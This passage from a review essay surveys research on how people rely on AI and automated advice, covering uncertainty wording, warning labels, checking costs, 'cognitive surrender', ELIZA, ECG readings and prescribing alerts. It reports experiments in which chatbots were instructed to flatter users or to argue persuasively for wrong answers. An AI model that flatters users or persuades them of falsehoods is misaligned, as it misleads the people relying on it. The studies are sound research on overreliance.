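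In one group, half of the AI's answers began with first-person expressions of uncertainty, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". In another, half began with impersonal ones, such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". A third group saw the same answers with no expressions of uncertainty, and a fourth had no AI.

| Group | Correct where the AI was right | Correct where the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
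| AI without doubt | 88.5% | 33.0% |
| AI with first-person doubt | 90.2% | 47.8% |
| AI with impersonal doubt | 88.7% | 40.1% |
| No AI | 77.9% | 64.7% |

First-person doubt raised accuracy across all eight questions from 63.9% to 72.8%, a statistically significant gain. Impersonal doubt had a smaller effect that could be due to chance. The breakdown into right and wrong AI answers was exploratory, but it suggests that first-person doubt helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, rather than just making them accept fewer. The questions were yes-or-no, so people who answered wrongly when the AI was wrong had agreed with it. By this measure, acceptance of wrong answers fell from 67.0% to 52.2%, while acceptance of right answers held steady. Sensitivity (d′), which measures how well people told the two apart, rose from 0.76 to 1.24.

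The researchers had placed the doubtful phrases at random, so they were no more common on wrong answers than on right ones. The phrases could still help because people could check the answers elsewhere. Participants in the first-person group said they had searched the internet for 34.1% of the questions with a doubtful answer, compared with 23.0% of the others. When the AI was wrong but expressed no doubt, they answered 43.6% of the questions correctly, more than participants who never saw any doubtful phrases. Some of them seem to have become more careful about all of the AI's answers.

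Expressions of doubt also lowered participants' accuracy on questions where the AI was right. In the impersonal group, accuracy on these questions was 83.1% when the AI's answer contained doubt and 94.8% when it did not. In the first-person group the drop was only a few points, but those participants were less willing to use the system again, scoring 2.91 on a five-point scale compared with 3.25 for people who saw no doubt.

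People without the AI still did best on the questions that the AI got wrong. They used an internet search for 92.9% of their answers, compared with 19.1% among people whose AI never expressed doubt. Access to an AI had replaced much of the searching, and first-person expressions of doubt restored only part of the accuracy lost as a result.

Doubt should help more if it is greater where the system is more likely to be wrong. Blanchard and colleagues summarise experiments by Steyvers and colleagues (2025), who adjusted the wording of an LLM's explanations to match its internal confidence. Users then got better at telling its correct answers from its incorrect ones.

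### Warnings about flattery

A chatbot's output can also be poor because it tells users what they want to hear, which researchers call sycophancy. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict in their lives with a chatbot. The researchers had instructed it to treat the user's behaviour as reasonable and justified, whatever the user had done.

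One group of participants saw no banner above the chat. A second saw a banner with a provenance label, "This chatbot is AI, not human." A third saw a warning that the chatbot "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong", and a fourth saw the same warning with an added sentence about harm to people's relationships and well-being. The banners stayed up throughout the conversation.

The provenance label had no detectable effect on any of the measured outcomes. Both flattery warnings made people trust the chatbot slightly less, consider it less objective and feel less inclined to return to it, with effects between 0.11 and 0.18 standard deviations. The warnings made little difference to how cared for and understood participants felt by the chatbot. They also did not clearly change how much participants thought they were in the right, or how willing they were to apologise or make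 amends.

It is quite possible that warnings slightly reduce the AI's influence, although Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that they change only how people see it. They had decided in advance to conclude that a warning had no meaningful effect only if the confidence interval ruled out a benefit of 0.15 standard deviations. For people's sense of being in the right, the intervals for the two flattery warnings include benefits of 0.19 and 0.20, so the result is inconclusive by that rule. The warnings reduced this sense by an estimated 0.08 and 0.09, not much less than the 0.11 by which they lowered perceived objectivity. The evidence of no meaningful effect is firmer for making amends, where the interval for the longer flattery warning rules out a benefit above 0.09.

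If the warnings did fail, one reason may be that participants had no way to check what they were told. A person who doubts a medical answer can look it up elsewhere, but can't look up who was right in a quarrel with a sister. Ibrahim and colleagues propose other explanations. Flattery may work by making people feel understood, which the warnings did not change, and people may accept that flattery sways others but doubt that it sways them. The experiment did not test any of these explanations.

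Blanchard and colleagues report that Spearing and colleagues (2025) warned participants in advance about AI as a source. The warning lowered participants' general trust in AI-generated information but did not significantly reduce the influence of particular false claims on their reasoning.

### Describing where the system fails

In three domains, Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) tested descriptions of the cases that an AI gets wrong. Blanchard and colleagues report that people who read the descriptions detected more of the AI's errors and relied on it more appropriately.

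A description of failures can improve discrimination directly, because the user can apply a stricter threshold to some answers than to others. The imaginary mushroom app makes 80 errors in 1,000 photos, and 50 of them are among the 100 photos of poisonous lookalikes. In the best case, a forager who knows which names are doubtful checks those 100 photos and finds 50 errors. A forager who knows only that the app can be wrong and checks 100 photos at random would find about eight. The description is useful only if the maker knows where the app fails and the forager can recognise those cases. Both conditions are harder to meet for a chatbot that answers questions about everything.

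Blanchard and colleagues judge general warnings to be the weakest tool overall and descriptions of failures a promising one, but few of their 18 studies tested either directly. Only those by Kıyak, Spearing and Bo and their colleagues tested a general warning or disclaimer, and only Cabrera's tested descriptions of where an AI fails. Blanchard and colleagues cite Bo's experiment as the most direct evidence that warnings change awareness more readily than behaviour, but this overlooks the reasoning questions, where the disclaimer did change behaviour, apparently for the better. Their table also omits the experiments with tissue samples and game-show transcripts. When those are included, the effects of warnings are better described as mixed than as weak.

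Features that made errors easier to find had the more dependable effects in the review. People followed fewer wrong answers when the answers included links to sources or when the explanations contained visible contradictions. Explanations alone made people follow more answers, both right and wrong.

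## Why people do not check

Checking an AI system's output takes time, and nobody can check everything. *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) cites an estimate that 88% of the utterances in information-seeking conversations contain a claim worth checking. Someone who skips a check may be using their time sensibly, but they are being uncritical if the check was available and worth the time.

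This is narrower than skipping the checking that a warning called for, because a cautious company may call for more checking than is worthwhile.

### When a check is worth its cost

A check pays when the loss it prevents, on average, is greater than its cost:

$$p \times c \times L > k$$

Here *p* is the chance that the output is wrong, *c* the chance that checking would catch the error, *L* the loss from acting on the error, and *k* the time and effort that checking takes.

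Suppose a shopkeeper asks a chatbot for the deadline of a tax form, and missing the deadline means a £100 fine. Looking the date up on the tax authority's website takes time worth £2, and the website is so confusing that the shopkeeper would catch a wrong date only half the time. If the chatbot gets 20% of such dates wrong, checking saves £10 on average (0.2 × 0.5 × £100), which is more than the £2 of time. If it gets 1% wrong, checking saves only 50p, and the shopkeeper is better off not checking. Checking is worthwhile only if the chatbot gets more than 4% of such dates wrong.

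If the deadline is instead for a £10,000 grant, the check is worth £50 on average even at an error rate of 1%, and it is worthwhile at any error rate above 0.04%. The shopkeeper could reasonably accept the chatbot's date for the tax form without checking it, but would be careless to do so for the grant.

The error rate that matters is the one for the kind of output a person has received. For a forager holding a possible death cap, that is the mushroom app's 50% error rate on poisonous lookalikes, not its overall rate of 8%. People rarely know any of the four numbers exactly, so it is fair to judge them by what they could have estimated at the time.

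A check can also make things worse if it leads to bad sources, even when it takes no time or effort. The rule assumes that this never happens. Yazan and colleagues cite five experiments by Aslett and colleagues (2024) in which searching online made people 18% to 22% more likely to rate false or misleading news articles as true.

### Why rare errors are harder to spot

Checking becomes less useful as a system improves, because there are fewer errors to catch and people who judge answers by how they look will catch a smaller share of them.

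Signal detection theory explains the second reason. A user with a d′ of 2 is good at telling right answers from wrong ones. Suppose this user wants to make as few mistakes as possible and considers accepting a wrong answer as bad as rejecting a right one. The best threshold for rejecting answers then catches 62% of the errors when one answer in five is wrong, but only 10% when one in a hundred is wrong.

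The user can tell right answers from wrong ones equally well in both cases. But when 99 answers in 100 are right, most of the suspicious-looking ones are right. A user who kept the old threshold for rejecting answers would reject about seven right answers for every error caught. Psychologists who study visual search call the tendency to miss rare targets the prevalence effect.

When errors are rare, people also get little practice at spotting them. At an error rate of 1%, about 60% of users who check their first 50 answers will find nothing wrong, and may conclude that checking is a waste of time. At 20%, almost everyone will have found an error by then.

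If the shopkeeper's chance of catching an error fell from 50% to 10%, checking the tax deadline at an error rate of 1% would be worth 10p instead of 50p. Comparing the deadline with the official date largely avoids this fall, because a wrong date is just as easy to spot when errors are rare. The shopkeeper still has to pay attention to the page. Some of the students in Manzey and colleagues' space-capsule experiment apparently did not pay attention to their readings.

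### Missing feedback

People who never find out which answers were wrong have little basis for estimating the error rate. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this matters. Participants first answered 30 two-option questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts, then discussed five of them with "an advisor", an LLM instructed to argue for a particular answer. In the first four conversations, the LLM was always right for some participants and always wrong for others. In the fifth, it argued against the participant's own answer. Some participants learned the right answer after each conversation, and others never did.

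Participants received a general warning that the advisor "may not always be correct" and were told to think critically. The table shows how often their final answer to the fifth question matched the LLM's.

| Fifth question | LLM's record so far | Learned the right answers | Did not learn them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant was unsure | Always right | 95% | 90% |
| Participant was unsure | Always wrong | 61% | 89% |
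| Participant was sure, and right | Always right | 67% | 38% |
| Participant was sure, and right | Always wrong | 21% | 48% |

The top two rows combine separate experiments with and without feedback. The bottom two come from a third experiment, which assigned feedback at random. In both comparisons, participants who had only the warning and no feedback followed an LLM that had been wrong four times in a row about as often as one that had been right four times. The difference between 38% and 48% could be due to chance. With feedback, participants followed the always-wrong LLM much less.

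Participants had some reason to follow the LLM. In the first two experiments, they got only 49% of the 30 questions right on their own, which is no better than chance. Someone with that record should defer, when they disagree, to any advisor who is right more than half the time. But participants did not know how badly they had done, and in the third experiment they were 95% confident, on average, in the answer that the LLM then argued against.

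Jones and colleagues also told participants not to use outside sources, so participants could check an answer only by thinking the question through again. The experiments therefore show that participants failed to learn to distrust the AI, not that they relied on it uncritically.

Outside the laboratory, people often get feedback late or not at all. A shopkeeper who misses a tax deadline gets a letter, but someone who follows poor career advice may never learn that other advice would have been better. An ordinary chatbot is also much harder to judge than one that is always wrong, because its occasional errors are spread among many good answers.

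### Weak incentives and the option of saying "I don't know"

People may not check because little depends on the answer. Marcoccia and colleagues tested this in their experiments, in which access to an AI almost eliminated "I don't know" answers. The questions were about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. In three of the five experiments, some participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer.

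In the fourth experiment, which had 843 participants, a reminder of these stakes accompanied every question:

| | No AI, no stakes | No AI, stakes | AI, no stakes | AI, stakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declined to answer | 32% | 41% | 2% | 8% |
| Answered correctly | 28% | 27% | 11% | 16% |

Participants also asked for the AI's advice less often when money was at stake, 4.5 times in six questions instead of 5.3. The next experiment displayed the advice automatically, and the results were similar. Having money at stake raised the share of right answers from 7% to 14% among people who saw the advice.

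The incentives therefore helped, but a large gap remained. Based on the figures in the table, participants playing for money lost an average of about 3 cents over the six questions without the AI and about 36 cents with it. Anyone who declined every question would have lost nothing.

The stakes were too small to make looking up the answers worthwhile. At a wage of $12 an hour, one minute of searching costs 20 cents, the full difference in pay between a right answer and a wrong one. Larger stakes might have closed more of the gap. Marcoccia and colleagues cite a 2000 experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick in which people made fewer commission errors when they were accountable for their accuracy.

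Participants could, however, decline to answer without penalty, so the effort of checking cannot explain why they stopped checking. Marcoccia and colleagues argue that participants cannot have been delegating sensibly either, because the AI was nearly always wrong. But the paper reports no warning, and someone who expected the AI to be right more than half the time would have expected to gain by giving its answer. The researchers also did not record whether participants looked for the answer elsewhere.

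### Training in AI and knowledge of the subject

Flawed AI suggestions can mislead even physicians trained in AI literacy, so not understanding how AI systems go wrong may be only part of why people fail to check. NEJM Clinician summarises a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. They worked through six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT (GPT-4o). The researchers randomly assigned one group to get suggestions without errors and the other to get suggestions with clinically significant errors inserted. About 70% of the physicians consulted ChatGPT, and those given the flawed suggestions scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning.

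Bad advice still influenced physicians after 20 hours of training. The trial had no untrained group, so it cannot show whether the training helped. The summary mentions no warning about these specific suggestions. Physicians who have learned in a course that chatbots sometimes err may still have little reason to expect planted errors in a particular case.

Yazan and colleagues gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions along with a chatbot's answers, half of which were wrong. Participants who knew more about chatbots were more accurate when the chatbot was wrong. This is some evidence that such knowledge helps, but the researchers did not assign it at random, so better-informed participants may have differed in other ways too.

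Knowledge of the subject may matter more than knowledge of AI, because it makes a check more likely to catch an error, but people often ask a chatbot because they don't know the subject. In Jones and colleagues' third experiment, the first four conversations were about questions on which participants felt confident. When participants disagreed with the LLM in these conversations and got no feedback, it persuaded them 81% of the time when it argued for the truth and 48% of the time when it argued for a falsehood. On the questions that participants in the second experiment felt least sure about, whether the LLM was telling the truth made no difference.

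### Persuasive presentation

A well-presented answer can make a user underestimate the chance that it is wrong. Jones and colleagues tested this by giving some participants a bare statement of the LLM's answer instead of a conversation. On the final question, where the LLM was always wrong, the bare statement persuaded 17% of participants, while the conversation persuaded 42%. In a fourth experiment, LLMs persuaded people in 83% of conversations, while human advisors did so in 65%. The LLMs' messages were about four times as long as the human advisors', although this was not the only difference between them.

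A longer explanation can by itself make people more confident in an answer. In experiments described by UC Irvine (2025), Steyvers and colleagues showed 301 Americans an LLM's answers to questions from a large test of academic knowledge and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. Participants consistently overestimated this likelihood. They were more confident in answers with longer explanations, even when the extra length did not make the answers more accurate. The university's account mentions no general warning, though in the second experiment the answers themselves expressed different degrees of doubt. Participants only rated answers, so the experiments show how presentation affects trust but not whether it stops people from checking.

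A highly conversational style can also make false information more credible, according to *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026). Liao and Sundar asked 477 people to help test what they described as a new AI health assistant. Each participant submitted one question and received false information in either a highly conversational style or a less conversational one. Participants found the information more credible in the highly conversational style, even when it was as implausible as the claim that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy.

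Yazan and colleagues similarly compared a warm chatbot with a neutral one. When the chatbots were wrong, participants agreed with the warm one more often. None of these experiments shows that style matters more than the other causes. Style is the easiest for a company to change, though a company that wants people to enjoy its chatbot has a reason to keep it warm.

### Cognitive surrender

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) combines several of these ideas under the name "cognitive surrender". It defines this as adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny, so that the output overrides the person's own intuition and deliberation. The paper contrasts this with cognitive offloading, in which a person gives part of the work to a tool, such as a calculator, but continues to reason about the problem. Psychologists often divide thinking into a fast, intuitive "System 1"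 and a slow, deliberate "System 2". The paper's broader theory, which includes cognitive surrender, adds AI as a "System 3" outside the brain.

They tested the idea with seven puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20. The right answer is 5 cents. Checking an answer to such a puzzle takes a few seconds and needs no outside source.

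Participants in the three experiments could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some puzzles, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the others, each with a short explanation. In the first experiment, which had 359 participants, people without the chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with access to it solved 71.0% when it was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. They opened it for slightly more than half of the puzzles, and when they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. They were also more confident than people without it, by about 12 points out of 100.

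A 30-second time limit in the second experiment lowered accuracy, but people who used the chatbot still did well when it was right and badly when it was wrong. The third experiment gave some participants 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and told them immediately after each puzzle whether they had solved it. Among those who opened the chatbot, the share who rejected its wrong answers rose from 20.0% to 42.3%, while the share who followed its right answers rose from 87.6% to 92.2%. Their d′, a measure of how well they distinguished right answers from wrong ones, rose from about 0.3 to 1.2. People evidently could evaluate the answers better when they had a reason to. The experiment does not show whether the money or the feedback caused the improvement, because the same participants received both.

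#### Objections

These results show that an AI's wrong answers lead people to make mistakes, but they are weaker evidence that people stopped thinking. Across all three experiments, participants who opened the chatbot when it was wrong followed its answer 73.2% of the time, and Shaw and Nave count all of these cases as surrender. But the chatbot's wrong answer was the one people are tempted to give even without it, and participants did not record an answer before opening the chatbot. Someone who had already thought "10 cents" and then saw the same answer from the chatbot would count as surrendering.

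The first experiment allows a rough estimate of how often the chatbot caused mistakes. The chatbot's wrong answers lowered accuracy by 14 percentage points overall, although people opened it for only about 53% of the puzzles it answered wrongly. If it affected only the people who opened it, it turned a right answer into a wrong one in about 27% of those consultations, on net. Participants would have missed most of the other puzzles they got wrong even without the chatbot.

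Access to the chatbot also helped participants overall. If it is right half the time, participants with access solve about 51% of the puzzles, compared with 46% for people without it. On these figures, access would help as long as the chatbot was right more than about 36% of the time. Shaw and Nave say that surrender is "not inherently irrational", since deferring to a system that performs better than oneself can be the best choice. They do not report warning participants, who had little reason to expect that a well-known chatbot would get half of the puzzles wrong.

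The theory also goes well beyond what the experiments tested. Wharton Executive Education (2026) presents it as showing that System 3 influences today's decisions as much as intuition and deliberation do. Experiments in which people solved seven puzzles with a chatbot available cannot establish that. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that Shaw and Nave did not test whether a chatbot's human-like features cause people to surrender.

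Some evidence of similar behaviour comes from outside the laboratory. In *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* (2026), software engineering students described how they stopped evaluating what AI produced, and some turned to it even more when they got stuck. One student had used AI for parts of a project that they had never programmed before. The AI began changing many things at once, and the student found it hard to tell whether it was on the right track. Another felt ashamed of relying on AI instead of their own knowledge. These accounts show that people can keep relying on AI while being well aware that they do, but they do not show how common this is. A student who cannot read database code also has no easy way to check it, so in that case the failure to check is at least partly due to lack of knowledge.

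### Which participants had a warning

Most of these experiments show people making mistakes with AI, not disregarding a warning about it. Only Jones and colleagues gave participants a general warning throughout their conversations with an LLM, and those participants could not look anything up. Liao and Sundar showed one group an icon warning that the information might be incorrect. No warning about the AI's answers appears in the published accounts of the experiments with films, puzzles and physicians' cases, although the physicians had completed their course.

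None of the experiments therefore shows that people who have been warned skip a check that is worth the effort, but they do suggest why this might happen. A warning that a system can make mistakes does not show people how often it makes them, make the consequences of a mistake worse, or give people enough knowledge of the subject to recognise one.

### What makes checking easier

People will probably check more if checking is cheaper or more likely to expose an error. Cutting the cost of the shopkeeper's check from £2 to £1 lowers the break-even error rate for the tax form from 4% to 2%. Raising the chance of catching an error from 50% to 100% has the same effect.

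Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, first watched 16 people think aloud as they answered questions with ChatGPT. Participants looked for sources to verify details, and treated contradictions in an explanation as a sign that the answer was unreliable. The researchers then gave 308 people difficult questions with answers from a fictional LLM, and varied whether the answers were right and whether they came with explanations or links to sources.

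Explanations made people rely more on all answers, while links made them rely more on right answers and less on wrong ones, so people with links were better at telling the two apart. People relied less on a wrong answer when its explanation contradicted itself than when the explanation was consistent or missing. Contradictions are easy to check for because the reader needs only the text.

Software could highlight contradictions when they occur. Links made participants more confident and less likely to ask follow-up questions, so they might falsely reassure someone who never clicks on them. Participants rarely clicked on the links in the earlier medical experiment by Kim, Liao and colleagues.

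A button can make checking even more convenient. Some of Liao and Sundar's participants could click a button to see whether evidence supported the health assistant's answer, and others had to click it before they could continue. Nearly half of those who had the choice clicked. The warning icon alone did not reduce trust, which fell only among people who clicked. People who chose to click may already have been more sceptical, so the required button is the better test. All of the information was false, so the experiment could not show whether people who checked a true answer would have kept trusting it.

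People do not always check answers, even when they can. Yazan and colleagues let participants consult any website and recorded their visits with a browser extension. Some participants always checked the chatbot's answers and others never did. Whether they checked depended mainly on attitudes they already had, such as trust in chatbots, and less on the answer itself. People who choose what to check this way waste effort on good answers and miss bad ones. But participants earned 10p for every question they answered, right or wrong, so mistakes did not reduce their pay.

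In the same experiment, participants who consulted a second AI system tended to be more accurate, but those who used ordinary web search did not. Participants chose their own sources, so the second system may not have caused the difference. Asking another chatbot is quick, but it won't reveal an error that both systems make.

Designers can also require people to think before they see or accept the AI's answer. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) discusses research on such "cognitive forcing functions", such as making the user wait for the AI's explanation. These functions reduced reliance on wrong answers but also on right ones, and people did not do significantly better than they would have without the AI.

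Answering first does not fully protect people either. All of Jones and colleagues' participants did so, and many still abandoned right answers they had been sure of. The main benefit of answering first may be that it shows people which outputs to check. In the earlier example of a person who is right 70% of the time and a system that is right 80% of the time, the system's answer has a 37% chance of being wrong if the two disagree, but only about a 10% chance if they agree. Someone with time for only a few checks should therefore check the disagreements. However, the person has to work out an answer to every question, which removes much of the reason for asking the system.

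## Rule-based systems in use

Hospitals and government agencies have used rule-based programs for decades, and there are records of what people did when the outputs were wrong. These records are harder to interpret than experiments because nobody assigned the errors at random. But they cover doctors with real patients and officials with real claimants, who had more at stake than experiment participants paid a few cents a question.

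### ELIZA

The best-known story about people and a rule-based program concerns ELIZA, which held typed conversations with its users (Weizenbaum, 1966). It usually imitated a Rogerian psychotherapist, who turns much of what a patient says into questions.

ELIZA searches the user's sentence for a keyword and applies a template that goes with that word. One of Weizenbaum's examples is "It seems that you hate me". The keyword "you" selects a template that matches any words, then "you", then any words, then "me", so the program splits the sentence into "It seems that", "you", "hate" and "me". The reply rule drops "It seems that" and puts "hate" between the stock phrase "What makes you think I" and the word "you", which produces "What makes you think I hate you". The rule would treat any other words between "you" and "me" the same way, whether or not they made sense.

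If a sentence contains no keyword, ELIZA prints a stock remark or refers back to something the user said earlier. In the conversation that Weizenbaum published, the user's last message is "Bullies", and the program prints a question about whether that has anything to do with the boyfriend mentioned near the start. A reader could easily take this for insight. The rules alone evidently produce such exchanges. *ELIZA Reanimated* (2025) describes running the recovered original code, which reproduced the published conversation except in two places where the code lacked a function.

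In his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, Weizenbaum recalled that his secretary had watched him work on the program for months and so must have known what it was. After a few exchanges with it, she asked him to leave the room. When he suggested recording everybody's conversations with it, people accused him of spying on their intimate thoughts.

Researchers now use "ELIZA effect" to mean the tendency to read understanding into a program's output. Weizenbaum explained in 1966 that the speaker supplies the understanding. If a psychiatrist answers "I went for a long boat ride" with "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes that the psychiatrist has some purpose in asking, not that he has never heard of boats. ELIZA's users made the same assumption about a program. According to *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (2024), Weizenbaum set out to study this kind of mistake but ended up spreading it,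 after a copy of ELIZA in another programming language became popular in universities.

The secretary did not rely uncritically on bad advice. She already knew that she was typing to a program, so a provenance label would have told her nothing new. ELIZA mostly asked questions, so it gave few answers that could be wrong, and nothing in the story suggests that she based a decision on its output. People can confide in a program, as they do in a diary, without relying on it for advice. Confiding does carry the risk that someone else might read the conversation, and asking Weizenbaum to leave was a sensible precaution. If a user had left a boyfriend because of ELIZA's question about him, that would have been reliance on its output.

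### How a computer reads an electrocardiogram

Computer readings of electrocardiograms are a much better test of the claim, because a doctor who accepts a wrong one may prescribe a drug the patient doesn't need. An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity through electrodes on the chest and limbs. On the recording, a normal heartbeat appears as a small bump, the P wave, when the upper chambers contract, then a tall spike when the lower chambers contract. In atrial fibrillation, the upper chambers quiver instead of contracting, so the P waves disappear and the spikes come at irregular intervals. The condition raises the risk of stroke, so doctors often prescribe anticoagulants, which help prevent clots but can cause bleeding.

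Philips (2003) describes the rule-based method in a guide for physicians. The program checks signal quality, finds the waves in each beat, measures their height, duration and shape, and compares the measurements with written criteria. For example, it reports fibrillation if P waves are missing in most of the twelve leads (different electrical views of the heart) and the rate of the lower chambers varies markedly. Within each diagnostic category, the criteria become stricter from one rule to the next, and the program prints the last statement whose criteria the patient meets.

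A heart that produces occasional extra beats also has an irregular rhythm, and if its P waves are small, the program may miss them. Both conditions for fibrillation then seem to be met. The rule is sensible but doesn't fit this patient, just as the clinic program's rules didn't fit the marathon runner.

The manufacturers warn doctors about such errors. GE Healthcare's *Marquette 12SL ECG Analysis Program Physician's Guide* (2019) requires a qualified physician to review the program's analyses, in a warning headed "Interpretation hazard". (The program is mostly rule-based, although GE added a neural-network tool in 2011 for patients with suspected acute heart disease.) A note by Philips (2019) also requires a physician to confirm each reading, and printouts commonly carry the word "unconfirmed" until then.

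"Unconfirmed" is a general warning, but unlike most notices in chat windows, it comes with a clear instruction, and the evidence the doctor needs for the check is on the same sheet of paper. GE's guide reports the program's accuracy in a section that begins on page 182.

### Experiments with wrong readings

*Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter* (Lindow, Kron and colleagues, 2019) describes a 2003 trial in which Tsai and colleagues had internal medicine residents read two equally difficult sets of ECGs, one with the computer's reading and one without. The computer's reading raised the share of correct interpretations from 53% to 68% when it was right, and lowered the share from 57% to 48% when it was wrong.

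The wrong computer readings caused some mistakes, but the residents misread 43% of the same ECGs when they had no computer reading. Most of the mistakes they made alongside a wrong reading would probably have happened anyway.

Lindow and colleagues also describe an older experiment by Hillson and colleagues, in which primary care physicians worked through simulated cases. Two of the ECGs came with a wrong computer reading of the heart's rhythm, and only 24% of the physicians corrected one and 10% the other. The computer readings also cut the time physicians spent on each ECG by 25%, so ignoring them would have made the work slower.

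Doctors' confidence may not help them much in deciding when to recheck a diagnosis. In *The Role of Computerized Diagnostic Proposals* (2017), a single computer suggestion made people more accurate when it was right and substantially less accurate when it was wrong. Their confidence was only weakly related to their accuracy.

A doctor can also check the ECG tracing and still be influenced by the computer's reading. *The effect of erroneous computer interpretation of ECGs on resident decision making* (2009) reports a trial in which 105 residents read one ECG and chose a treatment. Some also got a false computer reading of acute ischaemia, a shortage of blood to the heart muscle. The false reading made no clear difference to how they interpreted the ECG, but 30% of those who got it recommended a procedure to restore blood flow, compared with 10% of the others.

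The false reading raised the share who recommended the procedure from 25% to 54% even among residents who themselves thought the tracing showed ischaemia. They may have treated the computer as a second opinion that confirmed a doubtful diagnosis, which is a reasonable use of a program that is usually right. The trial used a single ECG, so the size of the effect could be different with other ECGs. Still, the result suggests that researchers who count only corrected diagnoses will miss part of the computer's influence.

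### Wrong readings in patients' records

*Misdiagnosis of atrial fibrillation and its clinical consequences* (Bogun, Anh and colleagues, 2004) re-examined 2,298 ECGs that a computer had labelled as atrial fibrillation. The label was wrong on 442 ECGs from 382 patients. For 92 of these patients (24%), the ordering physician did not correct the label. As a result, 39 patients started inappropriate treatment and 90 had unnecessary tests.

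Physicians therefore corrected the error for about three patients in four. This makes a general habit of uncritical reliance unlikely, although the uncorrected errors still mattered to the patients affected.

Lindow and colleagues collected every ECG that a program had labelled as atrial fibrillation or atrial flutter, a related rhythm in which the heart's upper chambers beat very fast, at 31 health centres in southern Sweden in the first half of 2016. The label was wrong for 89 of the 988 patients. The family doctor's own interpretation was on file for 77 of these 89, and the doctor had accepted the wrong label in 36 cases and corrected it in 41. Twelve patients wrongly received anticoagulants, though the researchers found no major bleeding in their records.

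Lack of expertise probably explains much of the difference from hospitals. Lindow and colleagues write that several of the false labels were hard to detect, and that nobody can expect a family doctor to be an expert reader of ECGs. In nine cases the doctor consulted a cardiologist, and the false diagnosis was corrected every time. One recording was falsely labelled as flutter because the patient had moved a leg. The lead that compares the two arms showed none of the supposed flutter waves, so anyone who knew to check it could have spotted the mistake.

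It is unclear how many of the 36 acceptances were uncritical. A doctor who studied the tracing and thought they saw fibrillation would leave the same note as one who copied the printout. Accepting the label may also have been a sensible bet. In the Swedish data, the program was right 93% of the time when it reported fibrillation but only 66% of the time when it reported flutter. Suppose a family doctor judges 85% of tracings correctly, whether or not the label is right:

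| Label on the printout | Right labels the doctor disputes | Wrong labels the doctor disputes | Disputes in which the doctor is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fibrillation (100 ECGs) | 14 of 93 | 6 of 7 | 6 of 20 (30%) |
| Flutter (100 ECGs) | 10 of 66 | 29 of 34 | 29 of 39 (74%) |

If this doctor disagreed with the printout and had only their own reading to set against it, they should usually accept a fibrillation label and reject a flutter label. Printing the two error rates would therefore be more useful than printing "unconfirmed". In practice the doctor can also ask a cardiologist, and it is harder to defend prescribing an anticoagulant on a doubtful tracing without asking one.

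A more recent paper, *Factors associated with physician modifications to automated ECG interpretations* (Chiu, Sahashi and colleagues, 2025), compared 159,630 reports by GE's 12SL program with the versions that physicians at a Los Angeles hospital finalised between 2011 and 2023. Physicians had changed 31.3% of the reports. They deleted "anterior infarct", a sign of damage from a heart attack, from 44.6% of the reports that contained it, and pacemaker-related terms from 58.2%. They deleted "sinus rhythm", the normal rhythm, from only 4.9%, so they were not accepting or rejecting everything alike.

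These figures aren't error rates, because any change of wording counted, and a report that nobody changed could still be wrong. Chiu and colleagues left out reports that no physician had reviewed and physicians who changed nearly everything. About half of the remaining reports came from eight physicians.

Physicians changed 42.2% of reports in 2011–12, a peak of 47.6% in 2015–16, and 18.4% in 2023. Chiu and colleagues think the fall may reflect better software, but growing complacency would have the same effect, and the data are consistent with both. Physicians with less than 15 years of experience changed 24.7% of reports, which fits the idea that junior doctors defer more. But the most experienced group, with over 36 years, changed only 28.4%, compared with 41.5% among those with 16 to 23 years.

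Computer readings still contain many errors. In *The most common errors in automatic ECG interpretation*, Kraik, Dykiert and colleagues (2025) had cardiologists read the ECGs of 526 people without seeing the computer's readings, and found that about 39% of the computer's readings were wrong. This is far above the 9% in Sweden, partly because they counted every kind of missed or falsely reported abnormality, while the Swedish figure covers only false reports of two rhythms. The error rate was 46% for people aged 60 or over and 32% for younger people. They did not study whether doctors corrected the errors.

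### Prescribing alerts

Many hospitals use software that alerts doctors when a prescription looks dangerous. Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, tested how people respond when the alerts are wrong. They gave 120 Australian medical students in the last two years of their degree a list of medicines to prescribe for each of nine fictional patients. Every list included one medicine that was unsafe for that patient.

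For three patients, the software gave no alerts, and the students knew this. For three others, it correctly flagged the unsafe medicine. For the last three, it missed the unsafe medicine and flagged a safe one. The researchers had told the students that the alerts were highly accurate but occasionally incorrect, and that they "should always double check with the inbuilt drug information reference". The students were to follow the reference if it disagreed with an alert, and they could open it from the alert.

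| Alerts | Missed the unsafe medicine (omission error) | Left out a safe medicine (commission error) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1% | 7.4% |
| Correct | 8.3% | 5.3% |
| Wrong | 77.8% | 64.3% |

Lyell and colleagues describe the first of these effects as "28.7% more" missed errors, but that is the difference in percentage points. Wrong alerts made students miss the unsafe medicine over 50% more often than they did with no alerts.

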